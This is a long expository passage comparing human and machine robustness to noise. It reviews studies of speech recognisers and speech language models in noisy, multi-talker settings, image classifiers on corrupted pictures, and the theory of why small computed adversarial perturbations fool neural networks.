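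In *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0*, Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2024) found mixtures of this kind in transcripts of American school lessons. In one lesson, the teacher set the pupils some questions and walked around the room while they talked. A small version of Whisper often mixed the target speaker's words with words it picked up from the children in the background, and at one point it wrote "the" 206 times in a row.

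On that lesson, a version of wav2vec 2.0 that the researchers had adapted to classrooms had a WER of 17.6%, compared with 27.0% for Whisper. On the noisiest lesson, from another set of recordings, the WERs were 41.5% and 55.8%. Whisper's robustness to noise therefore doesn't extend to every background, though a larger version might have made fewer errors.

The most demanding test of overlapping conversation comes from CHiME-9, the ninth in a series of public speech recognition challenges. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) describes up to eight people sitting around a table and holding up to four conversations at once. A single camera in the middle films everyone and records the sound. A system has to transcribe each person separately and work out who is talking with whom.

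The recognisers that used sound alone had word error rates (WERs) above 100%. The best ready-made system that also used video of each speaker's face had a WER of 55.4%, and training it further on recordings from the challenge reduced this to 49.9%. Most of the remaining errors were added words, as we would expect if other people's speech was still getting into each transcript.

Even the video system makes about one error for every two words spoken, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report how well a person would do. The people who prepared the correct transcripts listened to microphones near each speaker's mouth and watched close-up videos, so their transcripts don't show how much a listener could follow from the middle of the table.

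### Telling a recogniser whom to follow

Target-speaker recognition adds the missing cue, which identifies the talker to transcribe. One way is to give the system a recording of the target talking alone, as Griffith and colleagues did with their network.

Another approach starts with diarisation, or working out who speaks when. A separate program labels each moment by whether the target, someone else, both or nobody is speaking, and the recogniser processes the sound differently depending on the label. This doesn't require a clean sample of the target's voice, and engineers can add it to an existing recogniser such as Whisper. It helps most when people take turns. If two people start and stop together, they have the same pattern of labels, so the recogniser can't tell them apart by timing alone.

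Video supplies a cue that other voices can't mask. The CHiME-9 baseline uses the sound and a person's face to find when that person is speaking, then passes only those moments to a recogniser that combines the sound with lip movements. To group people into conversations, it assumes that people in the same conversation take turns, while people in different conversations often talk at the same time. This simple rule did fairly well, scoring 0.82, where 1 would mean no mistakes in grouping pairs of speakers.

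Performance depends heavily on the task. Griffith and colleagues' network did nearly as well as people when it had a clean sample of the voice and had to report one word. Natural conversation is much harder. Nguyen and colleagues report word error rates above 20% for it, despite many attempts to make recognisers more robust.

### Speech language models and two stories at once

A speech language model is a chatbot-style program that accepts sound as well as text, so a user can write an instruction such as "focus only on the female speaker". Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, used such instructions to compare six models with 40 people. Half of the people were native Hindi speakers and half were native Kannada speakers, and all spoke English as a second language.

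Each mixture contained a man and a woman telling different stories for about three minutes at equal power, with the same signal in both ears. The instruction identified the target talker by sex. Ten multiple-choice questions on each story followed, each with four options, so guessing would give 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and two of the models.

| Language | Listener or model | One voice | Target of two | Other voice |
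|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | People | 81.3% | 72.5% | 60.4% |
| English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| English | GPT-4o Audio | 95.3% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
| Hindi | People | 95.0% | 91.0% | 59.0% |
| Hindi | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| Hindi | GPT-4o Audio | 96.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Kannada | People | 96.7% | 80.8% | 45.0% |
| Kannada | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
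| Kannada | GPT-4o Audio | 95.5% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

In their native languages, people answered questions about the target story better than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did much better than people on the story that was supposed to be ignored, apart from the small open model Audio Flamingo 3, which did little better than guessing on Hindi and Kannada mixtures. GPT-4o did almost equally well on both stories, so the instruction to ignore one made little difference. Adding a third voice lowered the models' scores, but the gap between their scores on the target and on the other voices remained small.

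Kankanala and colleagues conclude that the models take in both voices in parallel and lack human selectivity. The scores fit this conclusion, but they don't show that the models would confuse the voices. The questions covered both stories, so a model that had understood both could get every answer right. A better test of selection would ask about a detail that differs between the stories, such as where one of the speakers lives, and count how often the model gives the other speaker's answer.

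Memory also puts people at a disadvantage on this test. They heard three minutes of speech and then answered 20 questions, whereas a model received the recording and the questions together and could use any part of the recording for each answer. Some of the difference on the ignored story may therefore come from forgetting. In English, the models were also compared with second-language listeners, who scored 14 or 15 points lower than in their native languages even with one voice.

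Speech language models can be less robust to many background voices than a recogniser followed by a text model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared the two designs on synthetic speech mixed with babble. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether a film review was positive or negative with 90.4% accuracy in clean speech and 80.2% at 0 dB, while Whisper followed by a language model lost 2.6 points. Gemini went from about two points ahead in clean speech to nearly six points behind at 0 dB. The experiment included no human listeners.

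More recent models still have trouble with fine detail in sound. *RAIL*, a benchmark by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests 26 audio models on 32 tasks covering five abilities. The models' average score was lowest for auditory processing, at 43.8, compared with 56.2 for knowledge. Auditory processing includes separating overlapping speech sounds, understanding distorted speech, locating sounds and judging rhythm and music. People ranked seventh overall, but they outscored every model on auditory processing, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best overall score.

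The auditory score averages seven different tasks, so the result doesn't measure the ability to follow one talker. It also relies on only 24 participants, who answered a subset of 20 questions per task, with two to five people answering each question. Even so, the same models can beat people on questions about two mixed stories and do worse on tasks that require fine distinctions between sounds. A person can often answer a question about a story after missing many of its words, and a language model probably can too.

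### Different mistakes at similar accuracy

When people can't make out part of a sentence, they tend to leave that part out. The University of Zurich reports that listeners in Patman and Chodroff's experiment almost always wrote grammatical text, but often only fragments of the sentence. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 frequently produced gibberish. Whisper usually produced a complete, grammatical sentence, but filled the gaps with words unrelated to what the speaker had said, which engineers call hallucination.

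The designs of the two recognisers help explain the difference. The training used for wav2vec 2.0 doesn't model how one part of the text depends on another, so it can output strings of letters that aren't words. Whisper generates each piece of text from both the sound and the text before it, so it learns which words tend to follow which, as a language model does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a speaker says "fable" in a sentence where "table" would be ten times as likely. In quiet, the evidence from the sound favours "fable" by 20 to 1, so "fable" is twice as likely overall. If noise weakens that evidence to 2 to 1, "table" becomes five times as likely as "fable". A recogniser that combines sound and context will then write "table", and the sentence will still read well. When noise hides the speech completely, the output depends only on which words are likely in context.

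People rely on expectations too, as Cherry's listeners did when they separated two passages read by the same speaker. But people can also tell that they missed something and leave a gap, which warns anyone reading the transcript in a way that a recogniser's fluent invented text does not.

Whisper's repetitions probably arise in a similar way. Once it has written "the the the", that text makes another "the" more likely, and the noisy sound may provide too little evidence to stop the repetition. De Oliveira and colleagues found that Whisper left out the fewest words of any recogniser they tested but added the most at low SNRs.

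Recognisers and people can therefore be equally accurate while giving different answers. In the second-language experiment, Kim and colleagues found that Whisper's transcripts differed substantially from listeners' transcripts, especially at lower SNRs, so they are a poor guide to what people will think they heard. Whisper's accuracy is still a reasonable guide to whether people will understand a recording, because the same recordings tend to be difficult for both. Across the clean, noisy and processed recordings used by de Oliveira and colleagues, the correlation between human accuracy and the accuracy of each Whisper model was between 0.82 and 0.87.

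Scores also don't show which features of the sound people use. Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*, studied how the speed of a sentence affects whether people hear its last word as "pill" or "peel", which has the longer vowel. Slow speech roughly 800 to 300 milliseconds before the word made people more likely to hear "pill", presumably because the vowel seemed short by comparison. Slow speech just before the word made them more likely to hear "peel".

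French speakers recognised "peel" in 77% of trials at normal speed, in 98% when the timing favoured it and in 43% when the timing favoured "pill". Native English speakers ignored timing when the speech was clear but relied on it in difficult acoustic conditions. A speech recogniser could match the native speakers' accuracy in noise without using timing in the same way, and an experimenter would have to vary the timing to find out whether it did.

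### Missing sounds inside a recogniser

Gessinger and colleagues used 30 long words and 30 made-up ones to test whether recognisers restore missing speech sounds as people do. In each item, they either added noise to one consonant (an "m", "n", "r" or "l") or replaced it with noise or silence.

The researchers examined the internal activity of Whisper large-v3 and wav2vec 2.0 rather than their transcripts. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from each layer's activity how a speaker would produce the sound. For "n", for example, the probes should detect that the tongue touches the ridge behind the upper teeth, air flows through the nose and the vocal cords vibrate. If the probes still detect these features after the sound is gone, the recogniser has restored some information about it from the rest of the word.

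Both recognisers restored less when noise replaced the consonant than when silence did, but people restore missing speech better when noise fills the gap. The recognisers tended to treat the noise as a speech sound, whereas people more readily hear it as a separate source covering the speech. When noise filled the gap, 74% of wav2vec 2.0's mistakes and 56% of Whisper's, in the layers where the probes worked best, were confusions with fricatives (hissing sounds such as "s" and "f").

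Wav2vec 2.0 showed better restoration than Whisper, although Whisper is much better at transcribing noisy speech. One reason may be that Meta first trained wav2vec 2.0 to identify hidden stretches of speech from their surroundings, a task that resembles restoration. Wav2vec 2.0 also did better with real words than with made-up ones, as people do, while Whisper showed no such difference.

Whisper's success in noise therefore probably doesn't depend on rebuilding each missing consonant in the layers that process sound. The probes didn't cover the later part of Whisper that writes the text, where knowledge of words could still fill in the missing consonants. To compare Whisper with people directly, researchers would also need to examine its transcripts and play the same recordings to listeners.

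### Hours of speech

The best recognisers have trained on far more speech than any person could hear. The figures below come from Gessinger and colleagues, Billa, and de Oliveira and colleagues. The last column shows how long the speech would take to play without a break.

| Recogniser | Hours of training speech | Continuous speech |
|---|---:|---:|
| wav2vec 2.0, with transcripts | 960 | 40 days |
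| wav2vec 2.0 large, without transcripts | 60,000 | 7 years |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 120,000 | 14 years |
| Whisper, original version | 680,000 | 78 years |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5,000,000 | 570 years |

Chodroff told the University of Zurich that people reach the same performance in "just a handful of years". Even someone who heard speech throughout 16 waking hours a day would have heard at most about 117,000 hours of it by the age of 20. Whisper large-v3 trained on more than 40 times as much. Parakeet trained on about 117,000 hours, and it did slightly better in noise than the large Whisper model in the experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues.

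Real exposure must be well below the limit, since nobody hears speech all day. If speech filled four hours of each day, a 20-year-old would have heard about 29,000 hours, a quarter of what Parakeet was trained on. But hours don't measure everything a learner receives. Whisper's recordings cover many languages and come with text, which an infant doesn't get. An infant can see who is talking and what they are talking about, and can speak and get a response.

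The kind of training speech matters as well as the amount. Attia and colleagues took a version of wav2vec 2.0 already trained on clean and noisy English and trained it further on 5,235 hours of untranscribed classroom recordings. After fine-tuning on a few hours of transcribed lessons, its average WER on one set of lessons was 17.7%, compared with 28.0% without the untranscribed recordings. Training from scratch on the same untranscribed recordings gave 30.3%, so the model benefited from both its earlier training on English and its exposure to classroom noise.

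## Recognising objects in noisy and corrupted images

Image networks have developed in much the same way as speech recognisers. In 2018, people recognised objects better than well-known networks did in most kinds of damaged photograph. By 2021, the best networks, most of them trained on far more images, had overtaken people on many of the same tests. But they still tend to fail on different images from the ones people find hard.

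### People and networks in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and three neural networks recognised objects in images degraded in twelve ways. The networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of patterned noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

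People and networks recognised objects about equally well when the researchers removed an image's colours or replaced them with their opposites. People were slightly better when the contrast was low, and their lead was larger with random noise, blur, rotated images and images that kept only fine detail. As the images got worse, the networks began to give some answers more often than others. In strong noise, one network classified almost every image as a bottle, while people continued to use all 16 categories about equally.

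People could still recognise objects in heavily corrupted images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, repeated the tests with new observers and left out the distortion levels at which people's average accuracy was below 20%. The table shows four of these cut-offs.

| Degradation | Strongest level with at least 20% correct | Next level, below 20% |
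|---|---:|---:|
| Random noise (black = 0, white = 1) | up to ±0.35 | up to ±0.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 5% of the original | 3% of the original |
| Blur (standard deviation) | 10 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Phase noise | up to ±120° | up to ±150° |

Phase noise shifts each of the wave patterns that make up an image by a random amount. For random noise, the researchers cut the contrast to 30% and then added a random number to every pixel. If an image's brightness originally had a standard deviation of 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, noise of up to ±0.35 on a 0-to-1 scale gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about −9 dB, which means the noise has about seven times the power of the image. People still did much better than guessing at this noise level.

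In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on damaged images. A network trained on one kind of damage beat people by a large margin on that kind, but the skill rarely carried over to other kinds. In the clearest failure, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, performed at chance level on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

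Training networks on more kinds of image damage didn't prepare them for unfamiliar noise. Two networks were each trained on eight kinds of image, with one type of noise left out. They did well on all eight but got only about 11% to 14% right on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it. People are unlikely to have had much practice with most of these degradations either, so it must be possible to recognise objects in noise without training on that exact noise.

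### Texture and shape

The networks may have failed because they recognised objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, whereas people relied on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images and asked people to choose the object they saw, telling them there was no right or wrong answer.

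The table includes only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out the many images for which people or networks gave a third answer. Even so, the difference is too large to be caused by a few confusing images.

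All four networks are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters all over the image. This design doesn't force a network to rely on texture, although it might seem to favour it. The researchers replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. Its share of shape choices was 81%, compared with 22% for the original ResNet-50.

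Training on ordinary photographs probably encourages networks to rely on texture, because a small patch is often enough to identify the object. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on the repainted photographs instead, the figure was 10%.

The network trained on repainted images also did better than the ordinary one on almost every degradation except blur, although it hadn't trained on any of them. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this to its use of shape. The variety of the training images could also have helped, since they included styles from tens of thousands of paintings.

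Later results suggest that a preference for shape isn't enough to make a network robust. The 2021 tests included networks trained to resist image changes computed to mislead them. These networks preferred shape more than nearly all the others, but the one with the strongest such training got 50.1% of the degraded images right, compared with 54.5% for a version without it. No network tested matched people's preference for shape, though several came closer than the four in the table.

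### Calculating error consistency

Error consistency, the measure of how far two observers fail on the same images, also works when their accuracies differ. If one observer gets a share p₁ of the images right and the other gets p₂, they will both be right or both be wrong by chance on a share

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

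κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a network classify the same 100 images, with these invented results.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person right | 62 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

The person is right on 80 images and the network on 70. By chance they would match on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the images. They actually match on 62 + 12 = 74, so

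κ = (0.74 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.32

These two observers couldn't score 1, because the network makes ten more mistakes than the person. If the network failed on all 20 images that the person got wrong and on ten others, the two would match on 90 images and κ would be 0.74.

The measure counts only whether each answer is right, so if a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a network mistakes the same image for a truck, that counts as agreement. A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two observers work in the same way.

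Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331 on the cue-conflict images, with shape counted as the right answer. ResNet-50's average with people was 0.068, barely above chance. Error consistency was far higher between networks. On edge drawings, two networks with quite different designs reached 0.793, so the networks' mistakes weren't random. The same images were difficult for different networks, and these were mostly not the images that people found difficult.

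### How larger training sets changed the results

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of images. Twelve sets used the earlier degradations, and the other five contained sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs altered to look like paintings. The table gives the average results for six networks.

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
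|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 with more data | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

ViT-L is a vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of relying on convolution. It was more accurate than people on average, and Noisy Student beat people by a large margin. But Noisy Student's mistakes were no more like people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with text from the web, made the most human-like mistakes of the 52 models.

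The best networks overtook people on 12 of the 17 sets, including the repainted photographs and images with random noise, low contrast, false colours, rotation, phase noise or only fine detail left. People still led on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blur. Most of these five remove texture or fine detail and leave the overall shape, which fits the earlier evidence that people rely on shape. The repainted photographs fit less well, because they also lack the object's normal texture and the networks still did better on them.

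On the five sets where people outperformed the networks, error consistency with people rose with a network's accuracy. On sketches, CLIP's errors were almost as consistent with people's as people's were with each other's. On the other twelve sets, more accurate networks did not make more humanlike mistakes. The networks may have outperformed people on those sets by using features that people ignore, in which case we would not expect them to make the same mistakes.

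### Distortions that networks haven't seen

The improvement after 2018 may reflect familiarity with the test distortions rather than general robustness. The usual test had been ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. A network trained on images collected from the web has probably seen all of these already, so its good score could be like those of the 2018 networks that did well only on the noise they had trained on.

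*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with six distortions designed to be rare even on the web. Some break the picture into bent vertical lines, shift and recolour strips of it, or brighten and darken alternate squares. Others cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, or rebuild it as a mosaic of small pictures. The stickers and the mosaic introduce parts of other images, so they resemble a competing source as well as a corruption. LAION-C was further than ImageNet-C from a large set of web images, at about 70 compared with about 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image collections.

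Nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory, and 58 vision models did the same task. Most models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, so familiarity with the usual corruptions had probably inflated their ImageNet-C scores. But the best models matched or beat the best person, which familiarity with these particular distortions can't easily explain. People still did better than the models on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Error consistency between people and models ranged from about 0 to 0.4.

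Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models (programs that accept both images and text). Both had significant difficulty with the distortions. The models date from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what the latest models can do.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on increasingly distorted images and found that they still make different mistakes. People's accuracy varied less than the models' from one kind of distortion to another. People also agreed with each other about which images were hard more than almost any model agreed with them. When one person misclassified an image, that error predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's.

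Recognising an object in a damaged image is also a different task from identifying the type of damage. *DistortBench* (2026) asked people and vision-language models to name the distortion in an image. When a noise-removal program had smoothed an image too much, people identified the problem 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. People identified white noise only 37.5% of the time, although they always recognised blur and rotation. The human scores are rough because they come from majority votes among three people on 256 images covering 27 distortions, with only seven images for Gaussian blur.

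### Data, training objective or architecture

The two versions of ResNet-50 in the 2021 table give the clearest evidence for the effect of training data. Both have the same architecture, but the one trained on 940 million images got 12 percentage points more of the degraded images right. Its mistakes were barely more like people's, with an error consistency of 0.211 instead of 0.208.

A statistical analysis of all 52 networks also found that larger training sets had the strongest effect on accuracy. Transformers had no significant advantage in accuracy overall, although architecture affected how much a network gained from more data. Larger training sets and transformers both improved error consistency. Networks trained on large collections often differed from the others in several ways, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

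The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Noisy Student and CLIP were trained on collections of similar size, but their error consistency with people was 0.169 and 0.281 respectively. Li and colleagues found that the scores of nine models trained on the same web collection had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other tests.

The variety of the training images matters too. SimCLR, a network that learns without labels, did unusually well in random noise and low contrast. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks did just as well when trained with labels and the same random changes to colour, size and sharpness, so the improvement came from the altered images rather than SimCLR's training objective. This is consistent with the failures of 2018, because training on altered images can help with some new degradations and not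 others.

The researchers also tried to find out why CLIP makes more human-like mistakes. They considered better labels as a possible reason, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. But training a ResNet-50 on labels from CLIP did not meaningfully improve its accuracy on damaged images or its agreement with people. Training to match images with text wasn't enough either, because a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the degradations. This objective seems to help only with a suitable architecture.

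Training data also strongly influences which mistakes a network makes. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but were trained on the same photographs, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones, scored only 0.10. On silhouettes, the two pairs scored almost the same, 0.71 and 0.67. Networks trained on the same images may learn the same shortcuts, such as identifying an animal by its fur, whatever their architecture.

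### How the tests affect the human scores

In the 2021 tests, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might score higher with longer viewing. Critics can therefore argue that the networks beat people only because people had so little time. The researchers kept the exposure brief to limit feedback in the brain, so the result compares the networks with a person's first glance. In the LAION-C experiment, people had 2.5 seconds to look and another two seconds to answer, and the best models still matched them. The images were different, so this doesn't show how much extra time would have helped on the 2021 tests.

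Forced choice can also distort the scores. A person who sees only "an animal with four legs" has to pick one of the 16 categories, and so does a very uncertain network. In 2018 the researchers added up a network's probabilities for all the narrow classes in each category. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so a very uncertain network could answer "dog" simply because that category had more classes to add. This may account for part of the networks' drift towards certain answers, though not for the "bottle" answers. The 2021 tests averaged the probabilities instead. The argument for forced choice is that it gives people and networks the same options, and that people can't be expected to choose among 1,000 classes. People failed to answer in time in only about 2% of the 2018 trials.

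Whether people or algorithms appear to do better can depend on how the images are chosen. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise them. They then measured how much recognition fell between the last recognisable version and the next, slightly smaller or blurrier one. It fell by 71 percentage points for people and only 14 for the algorithms they tested. The researchers took this as evidence that people use features the algorithms lack. Funke and colleagues report that when a network selected the fragments instead, its recognition fell sharply and people's fell only a little.

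For the degradation tests, the researchers chose photographs at random within each category, so the selection didn't favour people. But the photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so networks trained on ImageNet had already been given the undamaged versions with their labels, which could have raised their scores. LAION-C avoids this by using photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept separate from training. Its designers adjusted the distortions after testing them on models, to make them hard enough. That would tend to favour people, which makes the models' strong results more convincing.

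Most of the 2021 degradation tests had only four observers. Each completed more than a thousand trials under controlled conditions, so the results describe those four people precisely but show less about how much people vary. The low error consistency between people and networks is harder to attribute to the test conditions, because people were compared with each other under the same brief exposure and with the same 16 options, and they still agreed with each other more than with the networks.

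## Why small computed perturbations defeat image and speech networks

Random noise has to be strong to stop a good network from recognising an object or a sentence, but a computed perturbation can do so while too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, the average change was about 1.7 steps per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale, and the network labelled all the altered photographs in their examples "ostrich".

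They also compared computed changes with random noise on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A computed change with a standard deviation of about 6% of the range from black to white made one small network misclassify every digit. Random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors, and noise five times as strong caused errors on 5% of the digits.

Perturbations computed against one model also caused errors in others. Those computed against a simple linear classifier, at 14% of the range, made the same small network misclassify 48% of the digits. Some perturbations even worked on networks trained on entirely different examples, so the errors can't come only from accidents in one network's training.

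### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the errors came from small pockets of possible images, too rare for random noise to hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation that applies even to a classifier that only computes a weighted sum.

Suppose that such a classifier computes how far "cat" leads "dog" from n input numbers:

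lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For simplicity, let every weight have the same size, w, with some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the signs can lower each input that has a positive weight by ε and raise each input that has a negative weight by ε. Every change then reduces the lead by εw, and the total reduction is

ε × w × n

If the signs of the changes are random instead, about half of them raise the lead and half lower it. They mostly cancel, as heads and tails do in a long series of coin tosses, and the typical change that remains is

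ε × w × √n

The computed perturbation therefore has √n times the effect of random noise of the same size. The last column of the table gives this ratio in decibels, which is how much more power random noise would need to have the same typical effect.

| Input | Numbers (n) | Ratio (√n) | In decibels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | 28 | 29 dB |
| One second of speech at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 126 | 42 dB |
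| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 | 52 dB |

In an example with invented figures, "cat" leads "dog" by 5 for a photograph, and each weight is 0.0001 per brightness step. Changing every brightness value by one step in the worst direction reduces the lead by about 15, which puts "dog" ahead by about 10. Random changes of one step typically move the lead by 0.04. To move it by 5, they would have to be about 129 steps each, half the range from black to white.

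The figure for speech may be too high for any single letter, because each letter depends mostly on the nearby sound. If a letter depended on only a fiftieth of a second, or 320 samples, the advantage would be 25 dB, which is still enough for a faint computed signal to have the effect of loud noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the range, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable to people. A deeper network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changing each pixel of a photograph by about one brightness step made GoogLeNet misclassify it.

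If the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point an attacker reaches, one perturbation should work on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes barely visible patterns that each make a network misclassify most natural photographs and also work on other networks. This makes it unlikely that perturbations succeed by reaching isolated pockets of misclassified inputs.

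### Perturbation size as a signal-to-noise ratio

Image researchers often scale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so they write a perturbation of eight brightness steps as ε = 8/255. If every pixel changes by the full ε, then

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(standard deviation of the image ÷ ε)

The result depends on the photograph's contrast. The table uses standard deviations of 64 steps, as in the earlier example, and 32 steps for a photograph with half the contrast.

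| Perturbation size | SNR, standard deviation 64 | SNR, standard deviation 32 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1/255 | 36 dB | 30 dB |
| 4/255 | 24 dB | 18 dB |
| 8/255 | 18 dB | 12 dB |

Random noise at an SNR of 18 dB would be milder than any in the listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, where the SNR never exceeded 10 dB. But for a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, a computed perturbation at 18 dB does as much harm as random noise at about −34 dB, which has more than 2,000 times the power of the image. SNR is therefore a poor guide to how much a computed perturbation will harm a network.

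### What the linear account leaves out

The ratio of √n explains why random noise does so little, but not why such a small computed change is enough. The evidence for the right answer also adds up over all the pixels. In the invented example, a lead of 5 spread over 150,528 inputs amounts to a third of a brightness step per pixel, so only a larger perturbation can cancel it. If the lead had amounted to 20 steps per pixel, changes of one step would have been harmless, however many pixels the image had. A large input therefore makes a network vulnerable to small changes only if the network relies on evidence that is faint in each pixel.

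Real networks aren't linear either. Many use units that replace negative values with zero, which makes the network piecewise linear, with different slopes in each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that ordinary images and their perturbed versions lay in different pieces. It also found more changes of slope in the adversarial direction than in a random one, and concluded that this disproves the basic assumption of the linear account.

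That conclusion is probably too strong, because the sum can still grow large if the slopes change but most keep their sign. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased a perturbation, the class scores followed a few long, nearly straight lines. The linear account seems to be a good approximation of how small changes combine, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit.

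### Useful patterns that people don't use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on faint patterns because those patterns predict the right answer. Training rewards any pattern that helps the network predict correctly, whether or not a person can see it.

They call a pattern useful if its strength correlates with the correct class, and robust if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation. A faint texture that is a third of a brightness step stronger in cats than in dogs could be useful. But a perturbation of one step could reverse that difference, so the texture wouldn't be robust. The shape of an ear would survive such a small change.

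To test this, the researchers perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labeled it as that class. A picture might still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version, and in the other they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled "cat", for example.

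The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, consistent wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The consistent labels provide the stronger test. A network that had learned from the visible objects would label every ordinary dog as a cat and get almost everything wrong. The network instead scored 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned something from the perturbations that also holds in ordinary photographs.

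The researchers also built training images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist perturbations. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable resistance, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method.

This explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images. The original perturbations most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these images.

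Some researchers doubted the result when it appeared, but according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the sceptics who examined it ended up replicating and extending it. Their work also showed the result's limits. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy with random labels could come from visible features that the perturbations had slightly altered. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults in a particular network, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

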